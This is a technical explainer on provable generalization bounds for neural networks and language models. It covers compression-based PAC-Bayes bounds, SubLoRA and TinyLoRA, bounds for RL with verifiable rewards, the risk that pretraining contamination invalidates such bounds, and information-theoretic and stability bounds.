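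$$R(h)\le\hat R(h)+\Delta\sqrt{\frac{C\ln 2+2\ln C+\ln\frac1\delta}{2m}} .$$

The smallest possible $C$ is the model's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the model. No algorithm can compute this in general, but any compressed file that reproduces the model gives an upper limit on it. A poor compressor therefore makes the bound looser but still valid. If we ignore the small terms, a penalty of 10 percentage points requires about 35 examples per bit of $C$.

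### Early results on image networks

In 2017 Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy obtained a non-vacuous PAC-Bayes bound for a network that recognises the MNIST digits. They placed a normal distribution around the trained weights and retrained the network to make the bound small. Zhou, Veitch and colleagues avoided this retraining in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) by using existing methods for compressing networks to fit on small devices.

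Zhou and colleagues removed 67% of the parameters of MobileNet, a compact image network, and rounded the others to a short list of values. This reduced the file from 5.93 MiB to 452 KiB. Because the network also tolerated some noise in its weights, they could subtract another 102 KiB from its effective size, as in the single-weight example above. The compressed network classified 65% of the training images correctly, and the bound on its error for new images was 96.5%, compared with an error of 99.9% for random guessing among the 1,000 categories. The simple formula would have given about 126%, so the result also depended on a PAC-Bayes inequality that is tighter when the description is long relative to the data. They call their bounds "far from tight" and estimate that an effective size of about 30 KiB would give a sharp bound.

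They also checked whether memorisation makes a network harder to compress, which the argument from random labels leaves open. They trained a 56-layer network on CIFAR-10 several times, replacing a different share of the labels with random ones each time, and then removed weights. With half of the weights gone, every network still fitted its training data almost perfectly, even when all the labels were random. Beyond that point, training accuracy fell faster for networks trained on more random labels, so description length can be used to distinguish these networks.

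### Documents as examples

Lotfi and colleagues extended this approach to language models in 2023. Their main experiments covered pretraining, in which a network with random initial weights $\theta_0$ learns to predict web text. Because they counted each document as one example, the description had to be extremely short.

Their method, SubLoRA, shortens the description in several steps. Training adjusts only a short vector $w$ of $d$ numbers. A fixed random matrix $P$ expands $w$ into the entries of the LoRA matrices, whose products are then added to the initial weights:

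$$\theta=\theta_0+\mathrm{LoRA}(Pw).$$

A random number generator produces $\theta_0$ and $P$, so anyone who knows its starting value can recreate them, and only $w$ needs storing. Near the end of training, the method rounds every entry of $w$ to one of 11 or 17 levels and continues training so the model can adapt to the rounding. Arithmetic coding then gives shorter codes to the more common levels. With 25,000 entries and 11 levels, $w$ needs at most about 86,000 bits, compared with 2 billion for the 124 million weights of the smallest GPT-2 at 16 bits each. Recording which of 576 combinations of settings was chosen, such as the length of $w$ and the learning rate, adds about 9 bits.

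One of those settings was the weight $\alpha$ of the uniform guess that keeps the loss finite. A small $\alpha$ hardly changes the predictions but leaves the loss with a wide range, about 29 bits per token at $\alpha=0.0001$. At $\alpha=0.5$ the range falls to 15.6 bits, but the loss on a token that the model predicted with near certainty rises from almost zero to about 1 bit. Lotfi and colleagues could choose the best value without retraining the model. They also measured the training loss on 10,000 randomly chosen documents, which cut the calculation from three days on eight processors to 45 minutes on one. This sampling adds a margin of about 0.2 bits at 95% confidence when the range is 15.6 bits.

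The results for the smallest GPT-2 show how much the compression costs. All figures are in bits per token, and lower is better.

| Model | Bound on the loss | Loss on held-out text |
|---|---|---|
| SubLoRA | 12.12 | 10.53 |
| LoRA alone | 13.09 | 11.21 |
| Random projection alone | 14.59 | 13.85 |
| Ordinary training, then rounding and coding | 70.76 | 4.35 |
| Random guessing | 15.62 | |

SubLoRA has the best bound, only 1.6 bits above the compressed model's loss of 10.53 bits on held-out text. But that loss corresponds to choosing among about 1,480 equally likely tokens, compared with about 20 for the ordinary model's loss of 4.35 bits. The compressed model often writes ungrammatical text. One sample begins "th he the startedt at its" and continues similarly.

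The bound depends on what the model learned from the data. When Lotfi and colleagues shuffled the tokens within each training sequence, the bounds became looser, and the bound on next-token error became vacuous. Increasing the network from 124 million to 849 million weights left the bound on the loss almost unchanged, at 12.01 bits, whereas a bound based on the total number of weights would have become much looser.

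### Tokens as examples

Counting tokens instead of documents allows much longer descriptions. The inequality for dependent sequences that Lotfi and colleagues used in 2024 works as follows. For a fixed model, take the $i$th token and subtract its actual loss from the loss one would expect given all the preceding tokens:

$$Z_i=\mathbb E\big[R(h,X_i)\,\big|\,x_{<i}\big]-R(h,x_i).$$

Whatever the earlier tokens were, the expected value of $Z_i$ is zero. The running total of such differences is a martingale, like a gambler's winnings in a fair game, where the size of a bet may depend on past results but the expected gain is always zero. Azuma's inequality limits how far such a total can drift, in the same way that Hoeffding's inequality does for independent examples. Dividing the failure probability among all models as before gives

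$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\mathbb E\big[R(h,X_i)\,\big|\,x_{<i}\big]\le\hat R(h)+\hat\Delta\sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac1{P(h)}+\ln\frac1\delta}{2m}},$$

where $m$ is now the number of tokens and $\hat\Delta$ is the root mean square of the loss ranges at each position.

The extra examples make extreme compression unnecessary. A 10-point penalty requires 35 tokens per bit of description, so the Amber dataset's 1.2 trillion tokens allow a description of about 35 billion bits. LLaMA2-7B, an open model from Meta with seven billion weights, needs only about 14 billion bits at 2 bits per weight. Lotfi and colleagues used gzip to compress public versions of the LLaMA models that others had already rounded to 2, 3 or 4 bits per weight. For the 2-bit LLaMA2-7B, the bound is 4.28 bits per token, compared with 14.97 for random guessing. The model's most likely next token is wrong at most 47.5% of the time.

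Meta did not disclose the training data of these models, but the bound is still valid because it covers every model that the code can describe, regardless of how it was found. The bound holds whether LLaMA trained on some of the Amber text or none of it.

The bounds get worse for larger models because describing the model takes more bits while the dataset stays the same size. The penalty on the error rate is about 6 percentage points for seven billion weights at 2 bits each, and about 20 points for 70 billion. The paper's main table gives LLaMA2-70B a bound of 6.39 bits and an error of at most 58.26%. These figures probably belong to the chat version of the model, which has almost the same numbers in the paper's full list. That list gives the base model 6.14 bits and 56.24%.

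Lotfi and colleagues computed the same bound for Markov chains, which predict the next token from counts of what followed the last few tokens, to check whether a bound of this kind reflects only simple word statistics. The best chain used one token of context and had a bound of 10.5 bits on OpenWebText, a dataset of nine billion tokens. Longer contexts made the bound worse because the chain had to store more counts. A rounded version of the smallest GPT-2 had a bound of 7.6 bits with its full context, and unlike the SubLoRA model, it writes fluent text.

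### Only contexts that occurred in training

The left-hand side of the token bound averages only over contexts in the dataset. In supervised fine-tuning, a context is a prompt and the beginning of its answer. The token bound would therefore cover alternative next words in the answers to training prompts, but not the answers to new prompts.

Lotfi and colleagues argue that the quantity is still meaningful because the same context can continue in many ways, especially at the start of a sentence. They used LLaMA2-7B to estimate how uncertain the next token is in contexts from Amber. The uncertainty fell after the first few tokens but stayed high, and was about the same at positions 128 and 768. A model that had only memorised the actual continuations would do badly on newly drawn ones, so a non-vacuous bound requires some generalisation, though possibly only the kind that replaces a word with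 a synonym.

They also estimated the bounded quantity for four sizes of GPT-2 and compared it with the models' average results on other language tasks. The correlation was 97.9% with accuracy and 99.1% with perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the text. This is weak evidence, because the four models differ mainly in size and anything that improves with size would correlate in the same way. The bound itself can be worse for a better model. For versions of GPT-2 with rounded weights, it rose from 7.61 bits at 124 million weights to 10.47 bits at 774 million, although the larger model does better on those tasks.

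The restriction matters less in some applications, such as antibody design. Biologists often start from a known sequence and ask a model which changes to make, so the contexts of interest are in the dataset. For a model of 94 million weights trained on antibody sequences, the bound was 1.62 bits per token, compared with 4.86 for random guessing. The restriction matters more for a deployed assistant, since most of its prompts are new.

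### A tighter inequality

Hoeffding's and Azuma's inequalities allow for the possibility that the loss swings across its whole range from one token to the next. In practice it usually varies much less. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, derived an inequality that takes the actual variation into account, following earlier work by the mathematician David Freedman. Write $\mathcal C$ for the description length in nats divided by the number of tokens, with a small addition for the failure probability. The penalty is then

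$$\Delta\,\mathcal C+\Sigma\sqrt{\mathcal C}\qquad\text{instead of}\qquad\Delta\sqrt{\mathcal C/2},$$

where $\Sigma$ measures how much the loss varies around its expected value. Since nobody knows the true expected value, they replace it with the loss that the model itself would expect if its own predictions were correct. This makes $\Sigma$ computable from the training data.

When $\mathcal C$ is small, it is much smaller than its square root, so the new penalty can be far lower than Azuma's. Finzi and colleagues give an example with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, 3 bits per weight and 20 training tokens per weight. $\mathcal C$ is about 1/9, $\Sigma$ is about 1/10, and random guessing has a loss of about 11 nats per token. With $\Delta=11$, Azuma's penalty would be about 2.6 nats and the new one is about 1.3. Smoothing adds roughly 0.5 nats and rounding the weights adds 0.1, for a total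 gap of about 1.8 nats. The training loss is about 2 nats, so the bound is about 3.8. If $\mathcal C$ fell to 0.001 with the same $\Sigma$, Azuma's penalty would be 0.25 nats and the new one 0.014.

Training on about 20 tokens per weight gives the best model for a fixed amount of computation. If developers keep to this ratio, $\mathcal C$ stays constant as models grow, while the variation in the loss and the damage from rounding both fall. Finzi and colleagues confirmed these trends on the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion weights and have public training data. The Pythia bounds therefore improve with size, whereas the LLaMA bounds get worse because the dataset used for them does not grow with the model.

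Fine-tuning is a much harder case for this formula. Suppose a developer trains a rank-1 LoRA with 3 million trainable parameters on 10,000 answers of 300 tokens each, which gives only one token per parameter. At 3 bits per parameter, $\mathcal C$ is about 2.1 and the penalty is at least 23 nats, twice the loss from random guessing. The tighter inequality also requires an update with a short description, and it covers only contexts from the training data.

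### Restricting what training can select

A developer can also leave the weights unchanged and search for a better prompt, using a language model's probabilities as the prior. Akinwande and colleagues did this in 2023 to choose prompts for CLIP, a model that matches images with text. According to Madras and colleagues, some of the resulting bounds on ImageNet were within a few percentage points of the test error. These bounds did not require compressing the network, because its weights did not depend on the task's examples.

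Madras and colleagues wanted bounds for far less labelled data than ImageNet has. Their experiment on detecting hate speech with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash used at most 160 examples. They improved the prior by first giving the language model a sentence that described the task, which made sensible prompts more probable. The handwritten prompt "Does this input contain hate speech?" then took 27 nats to encode instead of 40. They also changed the search to minimise the bound itself, not just the training error. This search found "Is this hate speech?", which took only 17 nats and had a test error of 11.2%, with a bound of 46.8% at 90% confidence. A search for accuracy alone found a much longer prompt that took 83 nats and had a higher test error of 14.1%, with a bound of 163%.

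Black-box post-training limits the search in another way. An algorithm proposes changes to the model and uses the data only to learn which candidates score better. Suppose its random choices are fixed in advance and it makes $T$ pairwise comparisons. Each comparison has two possible outcomes, so the search can end in at most $2^T$ different models. If $P$ gives these models equal weight, $\ln(1/P(h))$ is at most $T\ln 2$. With 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, 100 comparisons give a penalty of 6 percentage points. The penalty does not depend on how many parameters the algorithm changes. But each comparison supplies at most one bit of information about the data, so a search with a good bound can learn only a little from its examples.

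### The guarantee belongs to the compressed model

A bound that relies on compression applies only to the compressed model. It proves nothing about the model that training originally produced, which may give different answers. In the GPT-2 experiments of 2023, the model that wrote good text had a bound of 70.76 bits, while the model with the informative bound could not write a sentence. Finzi and colleagues make the same criticism of bounds that count documents, writing that compressing a model more than 100-fold "cripples model performance".

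If the compressed model and the original rarely give different answers, a developer can extend the compressed model's guarantee to the original by running both on new prompts from the same distribution. If their answers differ on 2% of the prompts, the original's error rate can be at most 2 percentage points higher than the compressed model's, plus a sampling margin. The developer doesn't need to know the correct answers. The comparison would not help with SubLoRA, because the text a SubLoRA model produces has little in common with the original's.

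The other reply is to deploy the compressed model. This is realistic for the LLaMA models, since people had already published the rounded versions for ordinary use and nobody altered them to improve a bound. Bounds on the log loss, however, apply to the smoothed model. With $\alpha=0.05$, a developer deploying that exact model would have to draw about one token in twenty at random. Bounds on the error rate avoid this problem because they need no smoothing.

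The reply is stronger for fine-tuning, because only the update needs compressing and the base model can keep its full precision. But a short update may not teach the model enough. For 10,000 examples and a 10-point penalty, the $2\ln C$ term lowers the earlier limit of 284 bits to about 270. The 13 parameters in the title of Morris and colleagues' paper on reasoning would fit, since they take up 208 bits at 16 bits each.

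## Bounds for reinforcement learning with very small updates

An update of a few hundred bits can teach a model a task only if the base model already contains most of what the task needs. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, measured how few numbers fine-tuning needs to train. They kept the pretrained weights fixed and trained only a short vector of $d$ numbers, using the kind of random projection that SubLoRA later adopted. The "intrinsic dimension" of a task is the smallest $d$ that achieves 90% of the score from full fine-tuning.

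RoBERTa-Large, which has hundreds of millions of weights, needed only 207 numbers to reach this target on MRPC, a test of whether two sentences are paraphrases, and 774 on QQP. The smaller BERT-Base needed 1,608 on MRPC and 8,030 on QQP. Larger models generally needed fewer numbers. Aghajanyan and colleagues also pretrained a RoBERTa model from scratch and measured the intrinsic dimension of six tasks every 10,000 steps. It fell as pretraining continued, although pretraining never used the tasks' data.

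"Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning" derives a bound in which the gap is of the order of $\sqrt{d/m}$, where $d$ is the intrinsic dimension and $m$ is the number of training examples, but doesn't calculate it for any task. As a rough estimate, the simple bound at 16 bits per trained number gives a penalty of about 11 percentage points for QQP, which has 363,000 training examples, and about 56 points for MRPC, which has 3,700. So a low intrinsic dimension isn't enough for an informative bound if the dataset is also small.

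### Thirteen parameters

Morris and colleagues reduced the update much further for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Their method, TinyLoRA, starts from the singular value decomposition of each weight matrix $W$, which describes the matrix by its input directions $V$, its output directions $U$ and the factors $\Sigma$ by which it stretches each direction. TinyLoRA keeps only the $r$ directions with the largest factors and changes how they combine:

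$$W'=W+U\Sigma\left(\sum_{i=1}^{u}v_iP_i\right)V^\top .$$

The $P_i$ are fixed random matrices of size $r\times r$, and only the $u$ numbers $v_1,\dots,v_u$ are trained. Several weight matrices can share the same numbers, so a single number can determine the update for a whole network. Because $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ can be computed from the base model, and the $P_i$ from a random seed fixed in advance, the description only has to include the trained numbers.

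With 13 such numbers, or 26 bytes, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, went from 76% to 91% on GSM8K, a dataset of mathematical word problems. The dataset has 7,500 training problems, so the simple bound with equal weights gives a penalty of

$$\sqrt{\frac{208\ln 2+\ln 20}{2\times 7{,}500}}\approx 0.099,$$

or about 10 points at 95% confidence. If the model also solved 91% of its training problems, it would solve at least 81% of new ones from the same source, which is 5 points above the baseline.

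This is arithmetic, not a published bound. A real bound needs the accuracy on the training problems, but the 91% comes from validation problems. The description must also record how the 13 numbers map onto the network, since Morris and colleagues tried different ranks and ways of sharing numbers between matrices. If they list the options in advance, naming one of 1,000 combinations takes 10 bits and adds about a quarter of a point.

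The choice of baseline makes a bigger difference. In another of their experiments, with a different training set-up and a baseline taken from earlier work, the same model starts at 88.2% on GSM8K and reaches 91.8% after training 13 numbers. A guarantee of 81% would show no improvement over that baseline. Part of the 15-point gain in the first experiment may therefore come from details such as prompt format.

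Morris and colleagues suggest that the base model already has the knowledge needed for these problems, and that training mostly changes its style, for example by making its answers longer. If so, the result should depend on the base model, and tests of TinyLoRA on ten models in *How Low Can You Go* (Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues, 2026) show that it does. On MATH-500, a set of 500 harder problems, training four numbers raised the score of the base version of Qwen2.5-7B by 6.9 points, training 256 raised it by 16.9, and ordinary LoRA, which trained 81 million, raised it by 28.5. For base models of similar size from the Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek families, training four or fewer numbers raised the score by at most 1.9 points.

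Training 256 numbers gives more than half of LoRA's gain, but at 16 bits each they take up 4,096 bits. Keeping the bound's penalty to 10 points would then require about 143,000 training problems. An informative bound for an update that improves the model this much needs a far larger dataset than GSM8K, or fewer bits per number.

### Moving the randomness out of the model

Zhu, Alur and Kang used both in July 2026 to obtain what they describe as the first non-vacuous bounds for RLVR on models with billions of weights. They first had to deal with the randomness in the model's answers. In the simple bound, the loss is a fixed number for a given model and example, but a language model draws each token at random, so it may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next.

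Zhu and colleagues handle this with a known result called the Gumbel-max trick. At each step, the model gives every token $v$ in its vocabulary a score $\ell_v$. Sampling at temperature $\tau$ picks a token with probability proportional to $e^{\ell_v/\tau}$. One gets exactly the same probabilities by adding an independent random number $\xi_v$ to each score and picking the token with the highest total:

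$$y=\arg\max_v\left(\frac{\ell_v}{\tau}+\xi_v\right).$$

Each $\xi_v$ follows the standard Gumbel distribution, which one can sample by drawing $U$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and computing $-\ln(-\ln U)$. Suppose a model gives one token a probability of 80% and another 20%. With $\tau=1$, their scores can be the logarithms of these probabilities, $-0.22$ and $-1.61$. Adding the noise reverses their order in exactly 20% of draws.

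The noise for a whole answer is a table with one number for every vocabulary token at every position. The answer $g(x,\xi;h)$ is completely determined by the prompt $x$, the table $\xi$ and the update $h$. The tables have the same distribution for every update, so we can treat them as part of the data and apply the union bound as before. The tables are needed only for the proof. To evaluate a trained model, we can sample its answers in the ordinary way, because these have the same distribution as answers generated from random tables.

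### The theorem and its two errors

Let $\mathcal R(h)$ be the expected reward over new prompts and random answers, and let $\hat R_{m,n}(h)$ be the average reward over $m$ training prompts with $n$ answers each. For a reward with range $\Delta$ and an update that takes $C$ bits to describe, the theorem of Zhu and colleagues states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, for all updates at once,

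$$\mathcal R(h)\ge \hat R_{m,n}(h)-\Delta\left(1+\frac1{\sqrt n}\right)\sqrt{\frac{C\ln2+2\ln C+\ln\frac2\delta}{2m}} .$$

The "1" in the brackets accounts for the error from sampling prompts. Even if one knew the model's exact success rate on each training prompt, the average of these rates could still differ from the average over all prompts. The $1/\sqrt n$ accounts for the error from estimating each success rate from $n$ attempts. The proof allots half of the failure probability to each error and applies Hoeffding's inequality to both, with the same prior on short descriptions. The second term has the factor $1/\sqrt n$ because it involves $mn$ independent answers rather than $m$ independent prompts.

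Sampling more answers can make the error over generations arbitrarily small. At 64 answers per prompt, it is already an eighth of the error over prompts. Reducing the error over prompts requires a larger dataset or a shorter description.

Running the model 64 times on every prompt would take a lot of compute, so Zhu and colleagues measured the reward on a random sample of 4,096 training prompts. This adds a term of $\Delta\sqrt{\ln(3/\delta)/(2\times4{,}096)}$, or 2.2 points for a reward of 0 or 1 at 95% confidence. The term doesn't depend on the description length, as long as the model is fixed before anyone draws the sample.

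### From a large teacher to a small student

The penalty in the theorem depends only on the final update, not on how training found it. Zhu and colleagues use this in a method they call Progressive RLVR. They first train a teacher with reinforcement learning and an ordinary rank-64 LoRA, which has far too many parameters for an informative bound. They then train a student, a second copy of the base model with a TinyLoRA update, to imitate the teacher.

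The student learns to imitate the teacher through on-policy distillation. It writes its own answers, and its loss measures how far its probability distribution for each token is from the teacher's. This gives it feedback on every token, whereas reinforcement learning gives one reward for the whole answer. In the experiment on mathematics, students trained this way had 10% higher rewards on average than students trained directly with reinforcement learning for the same number of steps.

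In the last step, Zhu and colleagues round each number in the student's update to one of five levels. The update has 16 numbers for each of 249 weight matrices, or 3,984 in total. Storing every number separately at three bits would take 11,952 bits. Arithmetic coding reduces this to 7,642 bits for mathematics and 3,342 bits for programming, where more than 80% of the numbers fall on one level near zero. Storing the five levels themselves takes another 80 bits. Everything else in the update, such as the random seed and the number of trained values per matrix, is the same for all hypotheses and adds no bits.

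They tried ten different numbers of levels and kept the one that gave the best bound, so they add 4 bits to record the choice. If they compared the ten versions on the same 4,096 prompts, the sampling term should also allow for ten candidates, which would raise it from 2.2 to 2.8 points.

### The bounds in four domains

The base model was Qwen3.5-4B, with about four billion weights. The mathematics dataset has 456,285 problems, from high-school exercises to olympiad questions. The programming tasks come with unit tests, and the general-knowledge questions come from collections on medicine, law, logic and other subjects. In the text-to-SQL tasks, the model translates questions into database queries and can try out queries for up to five turns. In all four domains, the bound is on the share of correct answers.

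For mathematics, the description takes 7,726 bits in total. The failure probability is now divided among three errors, so $\ln(2/\delta)$ becomes $\ln(3/\delta)$, and the error over prompts is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{7{,}726\ln2+2\ln7{,}726+\ln60}{2\times456{,}285}}\approx0.077 .$$

The error over generations adds an eighth of this, about 1.0 point, and sampling the prompts adds 2.2, for a total of 10.9 points. The table applies the same formula to all four domains, using the dataset sizes and description lengths that Zhu and colleagues report.

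| Domain | Training prompts | Description (bits) | Error over prompts (points) | Total penalty (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 7.7 | 10.9 |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 4.9 | 7.7 |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 5.4 | 8.3 |
| Text-to-SQL | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 3.3 | 6.0 |

These totals agree with the paper's main result that the bounds lie within 6 to 11 points of the student's measured accuracy. The paper's breakdown differs slightly from the formula's results. It puts the error over prompts at 7 to 8 points in each of the first three domains, but the formula gives that much only for mathematics.

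The bounds are also 9 to 51 percentage points above the base model's accuracy, so they meet the strictest of the three standards for a non-vacuous bound. The largest margin was on text-to-SQL, where the base model got about 5% of the questions right and the bound guarantees about 56%. Text-to-SQL answers must follow a strict format, so some of the improvement may come from learning the format rather than writing better queries.

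The students kept 84 to 97% of their teachers' accuracy, although their updates were on average almost 15,000 times more compressible. A developer could reasonably deploy such a student, which was not true of the compressed GPT-2 models of 2023.

Both the distillation and the small update were necessary. Without distillation, the bound was 15% lower on average. With an ordinary rank-1 LoRA in place of TinyLoRA, the bound was vacuous at every number of levels. The blog post *Provable Generalization Bounds for RLVR at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) estimates that such an adapter is more than 500 times too large for a 10-point penalty with 500,000 prompts. With a rank-1 LoRA on a smaller base model of two billion weights, the bound was slightly better than random guessing but below the smaller model's accuracy before training.

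The update also needs an intermediate number of rounding levels. Rounding to only two levels loses so much information that accuracy collapses, while using many levels lengthens the description faster than it improves accuracy.

### How many examples the bound really uses

Each training run lasted 200 steps with 64 prompts per step, so the teacher and the student each trained on at most 12,800 prompts. Together, the two runs used less than 6% of the mathematics dataset. The bound may still count all 456,285 prompts, because the theorem doesn't require training to use each of them. But the average reward in the bound then comes mostly from problems that neither run used.

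This matters to a developer with less data. With only 25,600 mathematics prompts, the same student's error over prompts could have been as high as 32 points, rather than at most 7.7. A short training run may need only a few thousand prompts, but a useful bound for it needs hundreds of thousands.

The count also assumes that the prompts are independent. The 2.5 million text-to-SQL questions cover only 16,583 databases, with about 153 for each. This doesn't matter if users ask new questions about the same databases. But if they bring new databases, the number of independent examples is closer to 16,583, and the error over prompts rises from about 3 points to 41.

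### If the base model has already seen the problems

All of these calculations assume that the base model does not depend on the fine-tuning prompts. Suppose a model memorised the answers to 30% of the problems in a dataset during pretraining and can solve half of all other problems. Before any fine-tuning, it scores 65% on the dataset and 50% on new problems, a gap of 15 points. An update that changes nothing takes almost no bits to describe, so with several hundred thousand problems the theorem would put this gap at well under one point. The bound would be false because the dataset is not a fresh sample for this model.

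Comparing the fine-tuned model with the base model doesn't necessarily remove the problem. A small update might make memorised answers easier to retrieve, for example by teaching the model the expected answer format. The model's score on the dataset would then rise far more than its score on new problems, even though the update would still have a short description.

Earlier Qwen models give some reason to worry about this. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500 and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems, and Llama 3.1-8B for 3.8%. Neither model did this for any problem in a newer set. Wu and colleagues found similar signs of memorisation in the Qwen3 models.

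They also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, which contain no information about the right answers. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose anyway. On newly generated arithmetic problems, random rewards gave no reliable improvement, but correct rewards did, and the model trained with them exceeded the best of 16 attempts by the original model. So reinforcement learning can teach these models something they hadn't memorised, but a gain on public problems is weak evidence that it has done so.

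Zhu and colleagues call the base model fixed and describe the prior as independent of the training data, but they do not discuss whether the pretraining data contained the prompts. It could have, because their datasets were all public by 2025 and Qwen3.5 came out in February 2026. Wu and colleagues did not test Qwen3.5 or most of these datasets, so their results do not show that the bounds are wrong. But the stated 95% confidence depends on the prior being independent of the training data, and no one has yet checked for overlap.

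Morris and colleagues note that Qwen may respond unusually to tiny updates because its pretraining data contained similar examples. If so, the assumption is least safe for the models with the shortest updates, and therefore the smallest penalties. However, better mathematical pretraining could produce the same pattern without any memorised test problems.

A developer can avoid the problem by using prompts written after the base model was complete, or private data that was never online. Private data fits the use that Zhu and colleagues have in mind, "verified specialization", in which a company fine-tunes an open model on its own data and obtains a guaranteed accuracy before deploying it.

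### Limits of scale and domain

Zhu and colleagues tested no model with more than four billion weights, and note that deployed models are often orders of magnitude larger. Nobody has yet shown that an update to such a model can be short enough without losing too much accuracy. Results from Morris and colleagues give some reason for optimism, because larger Qwen2.5 models needed fewer trained parameters to reach 95% of the performance of full fine-tuning. But they tested only mathematics, and warn that the result may not hold in fields such as science or creative writing.

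The guarantee also does not extend beyond the distribution of the training prompts unless a developer has labelled examples from the new distribution. It covers tasks with several turns if the environment always responds in the same way to the same actions, or if its randomness can be treated as external noise, like the randomness in the model's own sampling. It does not cover live tools whose behaviour changes between training and deployment.

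The guarantee covers only the sampling temperature used in the measurement. Zhu and colleagues measured answers at temperature 1, but Kulkarni and colleagues note that developers often deploy models with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. A bound for greedy decoding would need a new measurement, though it would have no error from sampling generations.

All four experiments use rewards that a program can check. The theorem would also cover a reward model's score, provided the score is bounded and the reward model was complete before the prompts were sampled. Zhu and colleagues did not test this case.

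## The case for bounds that give only a rate

A developer with 10,000 examples and an ordinary LoRA gets a useless number from the simple bound, but the formula may still be informative. Its penalty grows with the square root of the update's length in bits and shrinks with the square root of the number of examples. If the true gap scales the same way, four times as much data will halve it, even if the bound is 600% before and 300% after. Some researchers therefore use bounds to learn which features of fine-tuning affect the gap, and how strongly. One family of such bounds measures how much the trained model depends on its training set as a whole, and another measures how much it depends on any single example.

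### How much the update reveals about its data

The standard bound on dependence on the whole training set comes from a 2017 paper by Aolin Xu and Maxim Raginsky. It uses the mutual information $I(W;S)$ between the update $W$ and the training set $S$, which is the amount by which knowing $S$ reduces one's uncertainty about $W$. If training ignored the data, this would be zero. The bound is

$$\big|\,\mathbb E[R(W)-\hat R(W)]\,\big|\le\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2\,I(W;S)}{m}},$$

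where $m$ is the number of examples and $\sigma$ measures how widely the loss varies. For a loss between 0 and 1, $\sigma$ is at most 1/2, so the limit becomes $\sqrt{I/(2m)}$ with $I$ in nats.

The proof compares the update's loss on the data that produced it with its loss on an imaginary second training set that had no influence on it. The expected loss on this second set equals the population loss. The KL divergence between the joint distributions of update and data in the two cases is $I(W;S)$. An average of $m$ losses varies by about $\sigma/\sqrt m$, and a divergence of $I$ can shift its expected value by at most $\sqrt{2I}$ times that amount.

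The bound limits the average gap over possible training sets and any randomness in training, so the gap in a single run can exceed it. It is attractive because a very long update can still carry little information about the data. For example, a billion-bit update that came out the same for every training set would carry none. But calculating $I$ for a real fine-tuning run would require knowing how the update varies across training sets that were never drawn.

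Zhu, Greenewald and colleagues (2024), in *Asymmetry in Low-Rank Adapters of Foundation Models*, avoid this problem by using the length of the update instead. An update can't carry more information than it has bits. A LoRA correction $BA$ of rank $r$ to a matrix with $d_{\mathrm{in}}$ inputs and $d_{\mathrm{out}}$ outputs has $r(d_{\mathrm{in}}+d_{\mathrm{out}})$ trained numbers. If $A$ stays at its random starting values and only $B$ is trained, $r\,d_{\mathrm{out}}$ remain. At $q$ bits per number, the limit on the expected gap falls from

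$$\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2\,q\,r\,(d_{\mathrm{in}}+d_{\mathrm{out}})\ln 2}{m}}\qquad\text{to}\qquad\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2\,q\,r\,d_{\mathrm{out}}\ln 2}{m}} .$$

For a square matrix, freezing $A$ makes the bound smaller by a factor of $\sqrt2$. Zhu, Greenewald and colleagues conclude that freezing $A$ can improve generalisation and lets a developer double the rank without loosening the bound.

For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix at rank 8 and 16 bits, with 10,000 examples and a loss between 0 and 1, training one factor gives

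$$\sqrt{\frac{8\times4{,}096\times16\times\ln2}{20{,}000}}\approx4.3,$$

and training both gives 6.0. The simple bound gave the same figure for this matrix, so replacing the information with the number of bits has removed the advantage of Xu and Raginsky's approach.

### Comparing two upper bounds

Upper bounds of 430% for one method and 600% for another are compatible with any ordering of the true gaps. The gap could be 3 percentage points when only $B$ is trained and 2 when both factors are. Proving that freezing $A$ makes the gap smaller would require a lower bound on the gap from training both factors that exceeds the upper bound for training only $B$. No such lower bound can exist here, because that upper bound is 430% and the gap cannot exceed 100%.

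The number of bits may also be a poor guide to the information here. Zhu, Greenewald and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on several tasks, starting from the same random $A$ each time. The trained $A$ matrices were similar across tasks, while the $B$ matrices differed. This suggests that the trained $A$ depends mainly on its starting values and carries little information about the data, although small differences could still carry a lot of information. If so, freezing $A$ removes half of the bits but little of the information, and Xu and Raginsky's original bound would barely change.

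The bound also doesn't explain why one should freeze $A$ and not $B$, since it gives both choices the same limit when the matrix is square. Yet at rank 8, RoBERTa-large averaged 87.4 on seven language tasks when only $B$ was trained and 85.1 when only $A$ was. Zhu, Greenewald and colleagues explain the difference with a separate argument about how well each version can fit the task. With $A$ frozen, the correction receives only eight random combinations of the layer's inputs, which may be enough if the inputs are redundant. With $B$ frozen, the correction is restricted to eight random directions among the 4,096 outputs, whatever the task requires.

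They also found that the gap between training and test accuracy for image classifiers was generally smaller when they trained only one factor. But a smaller gap doesn't always mean a better model. On one part of TerraIncognita, a dataset of wildlife photographs, training only $B$ at rank 8 gave a gap of 0.9 points and a test accuracy of 79.9%. Its training accuracy was therefore about 81%, below standard LoRA's test accuracy of 87.3%.

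### The stability of gradient descent

Stability bounds assume uniform stability, which means that replacing one training example changes the loss on any input by at most $\epsilon$. If we swap a training example for a fresh one and retrain, the loss on the fresh example changes by at most $\epsilon$. That loss was a test loss before the swap and is a training loss after it, so averaging over all the examples shows that the expected gap between test and training loss is at most $\epsilon$.

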